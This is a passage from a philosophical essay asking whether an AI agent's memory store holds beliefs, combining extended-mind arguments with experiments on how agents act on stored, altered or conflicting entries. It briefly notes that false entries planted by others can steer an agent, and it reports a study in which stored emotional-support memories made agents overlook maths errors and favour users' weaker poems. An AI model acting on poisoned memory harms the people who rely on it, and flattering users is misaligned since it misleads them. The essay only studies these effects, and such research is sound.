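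His example is Waldo, whose memory is only partly unreliable. Waldo writes "The museum is on 53rd Street" in his notebook. Later he learns that the museum has been torn down, and he remembers this without writing it down. If he also had in his head that the museum café makes a good latte, he would stop believing it or put it in the past tense. If he had written that sentence in his notebook instead, it would stay unchanged. Otto is worse off, since his notebook could have the address on page 10 and the demolition on page 20, and nothing would connect the two entries.

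Defenders of Otto can say that he is merely inconsistent, as people often are. Weiskopf accepts that people's beliefs needn't be perfectly consistent and that people can hold stubborn beliefs against the evidence. But he objects that it explains nothing to say Otto believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it has been demolished. We attribute beliefs partly to predict how people will respond to news, and it is hard to say what someone with both beliefs would do. A larger notebook would be more useful, but it would also make such conflicts more common.

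An agent's plain text file has the same defect, because correcting one line leaves the others unchanged. But Weiskopf says any way of updating would do, even a slow and deliberate one. Waldo could go through every page whenever he wrote a new sentence. Weiskopf's point is that hardly anyone does this, and perhaps nobody. Software can do some such updating routinely, as Codex and Mem0 do. So Weiskopf's reason for thinking that extended beliefs are rare or non-existent in people doesn't apply to agents.

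These systems still have to find the entries that need changing. A thousand entries form 499,500 pairs, so checking every pair would take many model calls, and a harness may compare a new entry only with those its search returns. Similarity is a poor guide to which entries need changing. Suppose the designer's client emails to say that another company has bought it. Her agent's entries about the deadline, the billing address and the person who approves payments may all be out of date, yet none of them closely resembles the news. Weiskopf links the difficulty to the frame problem, the old problem in AI of working out which of a system's assumptions a change affects.

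The agent's situation is also the reverse of Waldo's in one respect: Waldo updates the beliefs in his head when he learns something new, but his notebook stays out of date. An agent can correct its notes immediately, but its weights don't change after training. If a programming library renames a function, the old name is still in the weights, and the model may use it whenever the correction isn't in the context window. If a stored belief has to change along with related beliefs, the weights are a worse place to keep it than the notes file.

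Finally, a model may be able to reconcile entries as it reads them. Weiskopf says that Otto would have to be seriously inattentive to miss the conflict between his two sentences if they were side by side, and a context window can put an agent's entries side by side. He describes human beliefs as changing even in storage, which the agent's entries wouldn't do in this case. But his main argument is about predicting what people will do. If an agent reliably acted on the new information whenever it mattered, we could predict its behaviour well enough, even with an outdated sentence still on the disk. Experiments would have to show whether agents are that reliable, so for them this objection is more a test than a reason to rule out belief.

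### Knowing what is in the notebook

Most people think they know their own beliefs in a way nobody else can. Gertler imagines that Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The twins share one notebook, can't tell who wrote what, and trust all of it. If the entries are Otto's beliefs, they are Ingo's too, and each twin has the same access to the other's beliefs as to his own. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a process isn't introspection if it gives us knowledge of other people's minds in the same way as our own.

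One could answer that Otto still has special access to what he believes, because he only has to read the notebook, while Ingo also has to know how Otto uses it. Gertler replies with a case in which somebody replaces the notebook for an hour with a copy that differs only in saying "51st Street". Otto reads the copy to find out what he believes and gets the wrong answer, since he hasn't had it long enough for it to contain his beliefs. So Otto, too, has to assume that the notebook he is reading is the one he relies on.

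Clark and Chalmers allow some sharing. They say that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs could play the notebook's role for the other. They also answer the related complaint that Otto *perceives* his notes by saying that if Otto and the notebook are one system, reading is a flow of information within it. This reply assumes that the notebook is part of Otto, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that, but it does show that calling the reading "perception" assumes the notebook is not part of him.

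The situations Gertler describes are ordinary for software agents. Several agents can share a store, the designer can open her agent's notes in a text editor, and an application that handles file requests can return something other than what the agent wrote. The agent has no special access to its store, and in this respect the objection is at least as strong for software agents as it was for Otto.

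However, it is unclear whether a model has special access to anything else about itself. Researchers found the Othello network's record of the board by inspecting its activity from outside. When gpt-3.5-turbo said it didn't know Clark's word "wideware", a different instruction showed that the information was in its weights. If belief requires access like Inga's, an agent may have no beliefs anywhere. But the objection doesn't show that belief requires introspection, so an agent without such access could still have beliefs.

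Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, agrees that Otto's notes and ordinary stored beliefs play similar roles, but draws the more radical conclusion that neither is part of the mind, which she limits to present thoughts and experiences. Her earlier draft compares a person's thoughts to cars from one factory, which belong together because of where they were made, though the factory isn't one of them. For an agent, the weights and the notes file would then be parts of the factory. On this view, neither a stored entry nor anything in a sleeping person's memory could be a belief.

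### The store as a tool

Adams and Aizawa defend what they see as the common-sense view, that tools help us think but the thinking stays in the head. Most people multiply 347 by 957 on paper, for example, which keeps the columns lined up and saves them from having to remember what to carry. Rupert calls a more developed version of this idea embedded cognition. It holds that our thinking depends on our surroundings to a surprising degree, but that the surroundings aren't part of it. To find your best friend in a room with no one else in it, you don't need a detailed mental picture of the room, because you can look for something that moves. Rupert thinks we should prefer this view unless the more radical one, that our surroundings can be part of our thinking, explains more.

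The psychologist Donald Norman called such aids cognitive artifacts and argued that they often change the task rather than strengthen an ability. A map, for example, lets us see spatial relations that we would otherwise have to work out. Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to agents by comparing memory stores to shopping lists, which turn recall into recognition. They take only a practical lesson from the extended mind debate, which is that engineers choose where to draw the line between agent and environment, and that this choice affects performance.

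"Recognition" is not quite the right word for some entries. A shopper who reads "eggs" recognises something she had meant to buy, but the designer's agent reads a deadline that was never in its weights, so it has nothing to recognise. For private facts like this, the store replaces the impossible task of recalling the fact with the easy one of reading a sentence and using it. Norman's idea still applies, but such an entry supplies the fact as well as prompting the agent to use it.

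Describing the memory store as a tool accounts for much of what we know about agents. It explains why a better notes file can help an unchanged model and why a different model can benefit from the same file. It also avoids attributing beliefs about a wiki to anyone who hasn't read it.

But a tool normally has a user who already has a mind. If the shopper loses her list, she still knows her own kitchen and roughly what she wanted. Without its store, the designer's agent is left with a model that has no information about her clients. Someone who calls the store a tool should be able to say who uses it. If the answer is the model, this assumes that the model can use information for a purpose, which some philosophers also doubt.

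### Telling a tool from a part

Removing an agent's memory store doesn't settle whether it holds beliefs. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external component lowers performance, just as removing part of the brain would, but taking away a pencil also lowers performance at long multiplication. The fact that a store can be moved from one agent to another doesn't settle the question either, because a memory implant might also be transferable, and few functionalists would deny that an implant could be part of a mind.

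If the designer's agent learned of the takeover in conversation, and its notes about billing then changed or stopped guiding it without anyone telling it to revise them, Weiskopf would have much less reason to call the store inert. He allows that an external device could hold beliefs. His example is Wanda, who has an electronic memory plugged into her brain that updates along with everything else she remembers. By the same standard, a pencil-and-paper list that somebody has to correct line by line is a tool.

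The second would be a scientific law that covers both sides of the boundary. Adams and Aizawa predict that no interesting regularities will cover people together with all their memory aids, and Rupert asks for the same kind of evidence. Researchers could look for such a law directly in agents by training a model on a set of facts, giving another copy the same facts in notes, then adding conflicting facts and measuring the errors. If the errors grew in the same way in both cases, over many models and types of store, that would be some reason to treat weights and notes as one kind of memory. If each store had its own pattern, depending mostly on its search software, Rupert's description would be more plausible.

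Neither result would settle Adams and Aizawa's objection, because neither experiment measures whether anything in the agent has non-derived content. Perfect integration would not answer Gertler's objection either. It would show only that the store was as good as human memory, which she also places outside the mind.

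## Whose beliefs a memory store would hold

Otto is a believer before he picks up his notebook, so Clark and Chalmers only had to ask whether the entry about the museum was one of his beliefs. For the designer's agent, an earlier question is still open. If its entry about the 15th is a belief, something must have that belief, and there are at least four candidates:

- The trained model: one set of weights, which a great many customers use at once.
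- A running copy: the model as it works through one conversation or job.
- A thread: a series of running copies, each of which takes over the memories of the one before.
- The whole system of model, harness and store.

With older AI programs, it was clear whose beliefs a store held, because each program came with its own stores. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a classical agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent stores and consults them together whenever it acts. A language model, however, can work with one customer's store and switch to another's a second later.

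Asking an agent what it is doesn't settle whose beliefs its memory store would hold. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on different accounts of what they are. Some learned that they were their weights together with the tools, access and memory they act through. When these models could shape their successors, they mentioned tools 39–92% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 2–15% for models without the training. So an agent's answer to "What are you?" may mostly reflect what its developers taught it to say.

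### Threads and quasi-beliefs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads". He introduces the word "quasi-belief" to avoid having to decide first whether language models believe anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition: a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p.

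Interpretationists think that meeting this same condition is what it takes to have a belief. Chalmers uses it only to define a new term, "quasi-belief", so someone who thinks language models have no beliefs can still agree that they have quasi-beliefs. He considers quasi-beliefs easy to have. Even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them if it has a map of the apartment.

If the designer's agent schedules a reminder for the 12th, it quasi-believes that the invoices are due on the 15th. But this doesn't make the entry a quasi-belief, because quasi-belief is defined only in terms of behaviour, and the entry is at most part of what produces the behaviour. Using the term leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief, but we still have to identify whatever holds it, which is easy for one vacuum cleaner with one map and harder for an agent.

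Chalmers looks for the bearer of the beliefs by elimination, and Congdon summarises the steps. Chalmers rules out the weights because they are only numbers and compute nothing until hardware runs them. He also rules out any particular piece of hardware, since providers run many conversations on the same chips and can move a conversation to other chips between messages. The next candidate is a virtual instance, a single running copy of the model that different machines can run in turn. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* gives Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a single cart although computers around the world maintain it. A virtual instance survives a change of hardware but not a change of model, and services do switch models in the middle of a conversation without the user feeling that they are talking to somebody new.

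The remaining candidate is the thread, a series of running copies in which each succeeds the one before by receiving its conversational history as context. Chalmers calls this roughly a memory relation, and compares it with the television series *Severance*, in which some people have two personalities with separate memories in one body. A model that serves a thousand conversations is like the body, and the threads are like the personalities.

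The definition fits a single conversation better than a memory store. The designer's client sent the email during one conversation, and the designer asked what she had to do in another conversation weeks later. The second running copy received only a sentence that the harness had selected, with no history from the first. Strictly, then, a new thread began, and the entry passed from one quasi-believer to another. One could loosen the definition so that reading an earlier copy's notes is enough to continue the thread. But the looser definition would need a limit, because otherwise an agent that read the company wiki would count as the successor of everyone who had edited it.

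Congdon concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the scale of a single token, not a whole conversation. Some models send each token through a different subset of their weights, and he expects that one could alternate between two companies' models, token by token, and still get coherent text. Such switching seems a bigger problem for the model and the running copy than for the thread. If a conversation stayed coherent despite the switching, that would be because of the shared text, which is what defines a thread.

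He also objects that an instruction to act as a villain can instantly invert a model's quasi-beliefs. This is a good reason to be careful about attributing values to a model, but it matters less for the invoice deadline, because a model playing a villain who wanted to be paid would still have reason to invoice by the 15th.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) favours the virtual instance over the thread, even when the model changes during a conversation. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes one defence of this position. Later processing steps within a running copy draw on internal states from earlier steps as well as on the words, whereas a new model gets only the words.

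A notes file also passes on only words. On this view, the copy that read the client's email no longer exists when the designer asks her question, and nothing that could believe the entry exists in the weeks between. The entry could become an occurrent belief of the new copy, but it couldn't have been a dispositional belief during those weeks. Anyone who thinks it was needs to identify a believer that lasts as long as the file.

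### A character in the conversation

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, suggest that the bearer of the beliefs is a character. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who thinks that the lasting partner people seem to talk to is an illusion. He says that ten replies might come from ten data centres, connected only by a written record. He compares this to a doctor telling a patient that her next doctor will be the same doctor because the next one will receive a full transcript of the appointment.

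According to Keeling and Street, the character emerges between the user and the model as each tries to predict the other, so Birch is wrong to look for it inside the model. By Dennett's standard, which they adopt, the character has a mind if we have to attribute one to it to best predict the conversation.

Some characters fail this test. Suppose Roberta plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons and Dragons. Her friend can predict the queen's next move from the queen's desires, but he can predict it just as well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her idea of what the queen is like. The second explanation requires fewer minds, and it still works if Roberta stops playing the queen. So the queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street think that a language model's character passes, because the model has no unified psychology and so can't take Roberta's place in the explanation.

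They also compare the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking, because nothing the ball does could prove either of them wrong, whereas users can check their predictions about the character against what it says.

The comparison with Wilson is convincing. The claim about the model is weaker because it rests on early evidence, mainly that trained models produce text that makes no psychological sense outside their usual dialogues. If researchers found a coherent psychology in a model, its characters would be in the same position as the queen. Keeling and Street claim only that their view is plausible if interpretationism is true.

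They also say that a character that exists only as a possibility in the weights is a potential mind, and that it becomes an actual one in an exchange with a user or another model. The website agent has no such exchange between Tuesday and Monday. They could treat the gap as a kind of sleep, since Inga goes on believing things while she sleeps, but then the character would have to persist in the file and the weights without a conversation.

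*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment supporting the idea that an agent's character depends on what it has stored. In a simulated world of 50 agents, researchers gave one agent another's memory store and conversation history but kept its own persona prompt. They ran this for 24 hours, then swapped the two agents' roles in a second run. In both runs, the recipient behaved like the donor. On a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1, the similarity between the two agents' narration rose from 0.01 to 0.47 in one direction and to 0.22 in the other. All 88 of the recipients' narrated turns were closer to the donor's usual narration than to the recipient's own.

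So the written persona did little to keep the character stable. But the researchers moved the store and the conversation history together, and moving the history alone might have had the same effect.

### Doubts about a stable bearer

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that a language model agent is stable enough to have beliefs or goals in the usual sense. They set four conditions: the agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings and from other agents, remain the same agent during a run, remain the same from one run to the next, and not contradict itself.

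They argue that four features of language models make it hard to attribute beliefs to them. A model keeps no record of earlier exchanges, may answer the same prompt differently each time, may change its answer when the prompt is reworded slightly, and deals with the world only through text. They say a memory store doesn't solve these problems because "memory is just another form of context". The model takes in more text, but its weights stay the same and its next output may still contradict the record.

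They are right about how memory works, but their conclusion doesn't follow for everything that might hold the beliefs. The model keeps no record, which is a good reason not to attribute the beliefs to it, but the system that includes the store does keep one.

The worry about instability is harder to answer. If a small change of wording makes the agent ignore its note about the database, it is doubtful that the agent had a settled belief. People are inconsistent too, but Perrier and Bennett reply that a person stays the same person however we describe her, and that the law gives a corporation a similarly stable identity. They regard the seriousness of the problem for agents as largely an empirical question, and want developers to measure it before and after releasing an agent.

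Some engineers define an agent's identity by rule. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which the lasting agent consists of its identity, memory and code, while the model and harness are replaceable. A company can use such a rule to decide which program may continue an unfinished job. But the rule can't show that the program believes anything, just as the law that defines a corporation's identity can't show that the corporation does.

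A better reason to consider the whole system is Shanahan's point that a believer needs a way to check its beliefs against the world. His example in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) is a simple chatbot, which can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might even justify talk of selfhood. A language model gets these abilities from the harness and the store.

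### Four cases

The candidates give different answers when somebody moves, shares, copies or edits a store.

| Case | Trained model | Running copy | Thread | Whole system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different model takes over the store | New believer | New believer | Same believer, if memories carry over | Same believer with a new part, unless the model is essential |
| Many agents share one store | One believer, if they all use one model | One believer per copy | Several believers with some memories in common | One large believer or several overlapping ones |
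| Someone copies the store and the copies diverge | One believer that contradicts itself | Separate believers | Two branches with a common past | Two believers |
| A person edits an entry overnight | Nothing in the believer changes | The next copy simply reads the new text | The thread acquires a false memory | A belief changes without evidence |

**A different model.** Suppose the company with the website switches to another developer's model and keeps the notes file. Birch's doctors offer a parallel, but Otto does not, since nobody has given his notebook to a new brain. If a new doctor reads in the notes that a patient is allergic to penicillin, she comes to believe it, but we would say she learned it from the notes, not that her predecessor's belief continued in her.

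Keeling and Street answer that two copies of one model are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate than like two different doctors. This doesn't cover a switch to another developer's model, but they think a character can survive even that if the new model can continue it faithfully. In *The Princess Bride*, several men in turn are the Dread Pirate Roberts. For the line about the database, nearly any competent model could continue the character faithfully. Continuity is then so easy to achieve that perhaps nothing has continued except the file.

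**A shared store.** Perrier and Bennett think it is unclear whether ten agents that use one notes file are ten agents or ten views of one system. People share records too, as the doctors in a practice do, and Gertler's twins share a notebook. The answer affects how far an agent should trust an entry. The whole file would be a single believer's own memory, but for each of ten separate believers, most of it would be other agents' reports. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says that an agent should treat its own observations differently from the claims of an agent it has no reason to trust.

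The trained model is a poor candidate for the believer, even if the stores are separate. Suppose two designers work for the same client and use agents that run on the same model, but one agent's store has the current deadline and the other's has an old one. If the model were the believer, it would believe both dates, though neither is in its weights and no conversation has contained both.

An engineer copies the website agent's store and starts a second agent from it. A month later, one file lists Sunday as the day the database resets, and the other lists Saturday. Nothing like this happens to people, because photocopying Otto's notebook doesn't produce a second Otto. Philosophers have had to imagine similar cases, such as a machine that makes an exact replica of a traveller on Mars.

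Both agents continue the original thread equally well, but they can't both be identical to the original, since they aren't identical to each other. Derek Parfit argued that psychological connection matters more than identity, and that one person can be connected in this way to two later people. That connection is enough for beliefs to carry over, so each agent inherits the entries made before the copying and is responsible for the entries it makes afterwards. The design in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* avoids this situation by not allowing two hosts to act as the sole authority over one agent.

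Suppose the designer changes "15th" to "20th" in her agent's memory store while the agent is idle. This is much like a friend changing the address in Otto's notebook while he sleeps, so that he walks to the wrong street in the morning. If Otto and his notebook are one system, he acquires a false belief in his sleep; otherwise, he acquires it when he reads the page.

On a strict reading of Chalmers's definition, a changed history is no longer the history of the earlier copy, so changing a single digit might end a thread. It seems better to say that the thread continues with a false memory, as people do. An agent would also find it harder than Otto to notice the change. Otto might spot his friend's handwriting, but typed characters look the same whoever typed them, so the agent would need a log of edits or an old invoice to check the entry against.

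The designer may have had a good reason for the edit, such as a call from the client about a new deadline. Then the edit is a way to give the agent true information when she can't tell it directly. She could do the same for Otto by writing in his notebook, but she would have to tell Inga in person, and Inga could ask how she knew.

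## Experiments on whether agents act on what is stored

When the designer's agent reminded her to send an invoice, the entry about the 15th was in its context window. The logs can't show whether the entry affected the agent's decision to send the reminder. Researchers can test this by running the agent many times with the entry and many times without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how often it sends the reminder.

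### Measuring the effect of one entry

The effect of an entry is the difference between two rates:

effect = (share of runs with the entry in which the agent acts accordingly) − (share of runs without the entry in which it does the same)

Suppose the agent sends a reminder by the 12th in 46 of 50 runs with the entry and in 9 of 50 runs without it. The effect is 0.92 − 0.18 = 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.87. Another 100 runs would probably give a slightly different number, because a model's output varies by chance. A single run of each kind would show very little for the same reason. *ConMem* (2026) compares responses that differ only in whether the model had access to a memory. Because one response may be better than the other by luck, it judges the quality of the responses separately from whether the memory affected them.

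The agent may have sent the 9 reminders without the entry because it sometimes opened last month's invoice, which has the same deadline. Suppose we test the agent with and without the entry and the invoice, and it sends the reminder in 46 of 50 runs with both, 45 with the invoice alone, 46 with the entry alone and 5 with neither. Deleting the entry then changes almost nothing if the invoice is in the context window, although the entry raises the number of reminders from 5 to 46 when the invoice is missing. By Smith's causal clause, the entry isn't essential as long as the invoice is there. The results also don't show which document the model used when it had both, so the problem of Inspector Clouseau's two reasons remains.

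Researchers can also alter an entry instead of deleting it. If they change "15th" to "25th" and the reminder moves from the 12th to the 22nd, the agent is responding to the date in the entry. Deletion alone can't show this, because an agent might work differently just because it has notes, regardless of their content.

### Agents with and without their memories

Park and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on the characters in their simulated town. After two days of game time, they interviewed the characters with questions such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" Each character answered several times, each time with access to different parts of its memory stream. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the character's life also wrote answers in its voice. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers turned the rankings into scores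 with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to that used in chess.

| Source of the answers | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Character with its full memory stream | 29.89 |
| Character without reflections | 26.88 |
| Character without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Character without any of its stream | 21.21 |

For example, the character Abigail Chen denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel when she answered without her stored observations, but described his enthusiasm for poetry and art when she had them.

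This is good evidence that the stream as a whole affected what the characters said. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the experiment removed whole categories of record at once and measured how believable people found the answers. A character can give a believable answer that contradicts its records. For example, Rajiv said he hadn't been following the local election closely, which sounds natural, but he had heard that another character was running. The paper also describes the gap between the top and bottom scores as eight standard deviations. This figure depends partly on the number of participants, because the standard deviations measure the uncertainty of the ratings, which shrinks as more people take part.

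Some of what the characters said also came from the model's weights. One character, Yuriko, had a neighbour called Adam Smith, an economist, and said that he had written *Wealth of Nations*. As with Digital Andy, a better test would use facts that can't already be in the weights.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built tasks in which an agent has to use a fact from an earlier session. In the first session, a simulated user tells the agent the fact, such as the amount of a refund they have agreed on, and forbids it to act on the fact yet. Software checks that the text of the later task doesn't contain the fact and that the agent can't work it out with its tools. In early trials, some agents paid the refund in the first session, so they seemed to succeed in the later one without remembering anything. After that, the researchers counted a success only if the agent made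 the required change during the later session.

Without a memory store, the agents failed every task that depended on an earlier fact, across three areas of work and three levels of difficulty. With a store, they succeeded on 55% to 100% of the easiest of these tasks, depending on the type of store and the area. This is about as close as an experiment can come to showing that stored information was essential in Smith's sense. The main results are for gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

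The store didn't guarantee success, though. On the hardest tasks, the user had changed the fact since first stating it, and a search by embeddings could return the old value alongside the new one. The search returned the latest value in 55 sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true number may be slightly higher, because a person who checked 100 of the automatic judgements found 7 errors, and in all 7 the software had missed that the agent used the fact. Even so, the agent clearly didn't act on everything it read, so a list of what the harness retrieved would overstate what the agent acted on.

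### Altered records and rules

Mishra and Mishra's experiment shows that agents use stored facts. Other experiments ask what happens when the stored text is wrong.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store past tasks with their outputs. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one detects attacks on networks. For each new task, the harness retrieves the most similar past tasks and their outputs as examples. The researchers found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call experience-following.

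That correlation could arise even in a driving agent with no memory, because similar traffic situations usually call for similar paths. A second comparison better isolates the store's influence. For each task, the researchers retrieved the same records but replaced the agent's own past path with the correct one, and the agent immediately did better. Since the task and the choice of records were the same, errors in the stored paths must have been making the agent's driving worse.

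Errors can build up because each new run may be stored as an example for later ones. With a fixed set of 180 correct records, the driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of cases. When it stored every run, its success rate fell to 32.5%, although it had over 2,000 records by the end. When it stored only runs that were close to the correct answer, its success rate was 50.9%. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers report that output also followed stored records with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

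However, these records are examples of what the agent did in a given situation, not claims that something is the case, and the agent does something similar. The designer's agent could find a record of last month's reminder and send another on the 12th without having any view about when her invoices were due. Xiong and colleagues' results show that agents imitate their records, but they don't show that agents believe them.

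Rules are closer to beliefs, because they make general claims. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested rules on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps. GPT-5.5 first wrote pairs of reusable instructions, called skills. The skills in each pair had the same purpose, but one contained a correct rule about how to proceed and the other an incorrect rule. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted all 30 tasks once with the correct skills, once with the incorrect ones and once with none. It succeeded on 40% of tasks with correct skills, 20% with incorrect skills and 23% without any.

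The content of the rules mattered, with a gap of 20 percentage points between the correct and incorrect versions. It is less clear that the incorrect rules did harm, since 20% and 23% of 30 tasks differ by only about one task, and there is no estimate of how much the results would vary by chance. The researchers also replaced whole sets of skills, so their result doesn't give the effect of any single entry.

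Wang and colleagues raise a further difficulty for experiments that delete entries. An agent may relearn a deleted rule from records of what it did under that rule, which they call error reproduction. Suppose the designer's agent stores a false rule that the client accepts invoices only as printed letters. The agent posts the next few invoices, and the harness records this. If somebody then deletes the rule, the agent may find the posted invoices when it next draws lessons from its records, and arrive at the same rule again. Wang and colleagues say their evidence that this happens is only a correlation, but an experimenter who wants to remove a rule may also have to remove the records of what the agent did under it.

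False entries that somebody else plants in a store can also guide what an agent does later.

The effect of an entry can depend heavily on what kind of text it is. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared detailed records of past tasks with short lessons that a model had drawn from them. They deleted the text, garbled it, or replaced it with unrelated text, and measured how often the agent still succeeded. They tested four agent designs and 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

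Tampering with the detailed records usually reduced the agents' performance sharply. In a simulation of household chores, one design with a large Qwen3 model succeeded in 78.4% of tasks normally and 47.8% when the researchers swapped one set of records for irrelevant ones. When they replaced its lessons with meaningless symbols instead, it still succeeded in 77.6%. Another design stored only lessons. Its performance fell when the researchers removed the lessons but changed little when they replaced them with irrelevant or meaningless text. If the researchers had only deleted the lessons, they might have concluded that the agent relied on what the lessons said.

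Garbling the lessons changed little, which seems to count against the idea that entries are beliefs, since a short general sentence looks more like a belief than a log does. But the lessons were often vague, which Zhao and colleagues give as one cause of their results. One example advised the agent to look up the exact name or title when search results were ambiguous. A competent model would probably do that anyway, even if the advice were garbled. The content did matter in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the false rules were specific. The deadline of the 15th is even more specific, and a model could not guess it from general competence.

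The success rate is also a coarse measure, because a lesson could change the route an agent takes without changing whether it finishes the task. On questions of general knowledge, even changes to the detailed records made little difference in some tests. One Qwen3 model's accuracy on a set of questions that required combining several facts was 62% with the original text and between 63% and 65% under every alteration. The model could presumably answer these questions about as well from its weights.

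Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, came closer to changing a single belief. They wrote a correct and an incorrect version of a chatbot's reply that differed in only one claim, and gave each version to the software that updates the chatbot's memory. An error can also persist outside the memory store, because the user's next question may take it for granted. To separate the two effects, they ran each conversation in four ways, with the error in memory, in the reply that the user's next question responded to, in both, or in neither. The effect of the memory is the rate of the error when it is only in memory, minus the rate when it is in neither place.

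In tests on two small models, errors generally faded as the conversation went on, but they lasted longer if they had entered through the memory. Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, correcting the questions removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. An error that had disappeared from the chatbot's ordinary replies could still appear when the researchers asked about it directly, or show up as a higher probability for the wrong answer. This resembles a dispositional belief, which someone can have for a long time without mentioning it. An experimenter who only watches what an agent happens to do may therefore underestimate a memory entry's effect.

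A memory entry can have effects that go well beyond its content. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compares agents in new sessions with and without memories of earlier, harmless conversations. When the users in those conversations had wanted emotional support, agents with the memories were more likely to miss errors in mathematics and to prefer the user's weaker poems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker poems 55% of the time with the memories, up from 21% without them. Even if the agent believed that a user wanted kindness, that wouldn't be evidence that a poem was good. The memory seems to have changed the agent's manner in general, so a large effect doesn't show that the agent accepted a particular claim.

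### When an entry contradicts something else

In most of these experiments, the agent had little reason to doubt what was in its store, but a knowledge conflict gives it a reason. To create one, researchers first ask the model a question without any extra text to see what it answers from its weights. They then put a passage that contradicts this answer into the context window and ask again. For example, the passage may give the new name of a programming function that the model learned under its old name.

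*That's Deprecated!* (2025), which uses this method for computer code, sorts the second answers into those that match the model's weights, those that follow the passage, and all others. The share of answers that follow the passage is often called the adoption rate. The adoption rate here is roughly the effect of the passage, because the researchers chose questions that the model had answered differently without it.

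Longpre and colleagues formally described conflicts between a passage and a model's weights in 2021 and gave researchers a way to test for them, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). Xie and colleagues later compared how readily different models accepted the passage, and described the models as "chameleons" or as "stubborn". The language models in agents have changed so much since then that the early adoption rates would be weak evidence about agents in 2026. This literature often uses "memory" for the weights, so in a "context-memory conflict" an agent's memory store is part of the context.

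Researchers have also looked inside models for what determines whether they follow the passage or their training. Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that some attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, promote the passage while others promote what the model learned in training. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes only slightly. There may therefore be no single place in the network where the model accepts or rejects an entry.

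#### How sure the model is

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a test of how far a passage that contradicts a model's answer can persuade the model. The researchers also estimated the model's uncertainty from how much its answers varied in meaning. The strongest and most consistent sign that the passage would not persuade the model was that the fact changes over time or is disputed, which was a better predictor than how well known the fact was. This is surprising because one would expect a model to give way more easily when it is unsure of its own answer, and the researchers had expected models to be in conflict with themselves about such facts, since the training text contains several answers.

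A sensible reader would do nearly the opposite. Companies change their leaders, so a new document about who runs a company deserves more trust than one that gives a new date for the French Revolution. This behavior is also a problem for agents, because facts that change are the ones most worth writing down.

#### Dates, labels, sources and competing passages

An entry can also conflict with other text in the context window. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied this in *The Memory Trust Gap* with four Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In a typical case, a stored note says that a meeting is in Room A, while a current calendar entry in the prompt says Room B. The model must choose among three rooms, and its reliance on the note is the rate at which it chooses Room A.

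When the note looked like an ordinary old note, reliance on it was 0.19 for the smallest model and practically zero for the three larger models. Hu and Ramachandran then made it increasingly plausible that the note was current. Reliance rose from 0.00 to 0.02, then to 0.94 and finally to 1.00 for the largest model, but only from 0.19 to 0.63 for the smallest.

To find out which features were responsible, they varied four of them independently, which gave 16 versions of each case. The effect of a feature is the average reliance over the 8 versions that have it, minus the average over the 8 that don't.

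| Change to the note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the label that marks it as a note | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Dating it later than the current information | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| Giving it an official-sounding source | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Placing it first instead of last | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

The date mattered most for the two larger models. They relied on the note much more once it was even one day newer than the calendar entry, and a separate test showed that they could read the dates correctly. Hu and Ramachandran treat this as a weakness because the calendar was right in every case, but when two sources disagree about a meeting room, it is often reasonable to trust the newer one. The larger models' response to the date is encouraging on the question of belief, because beliefs should respond to evidence,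 and a date is evidence about which claim is current.

All four models relied on a sentence less when a label marked it as a note. On this test, then, they treated stored text as one somewhat doubtful source among others, whereas Otto trusts his notebook automatically. An official-sounding source had only a small effect at every size.

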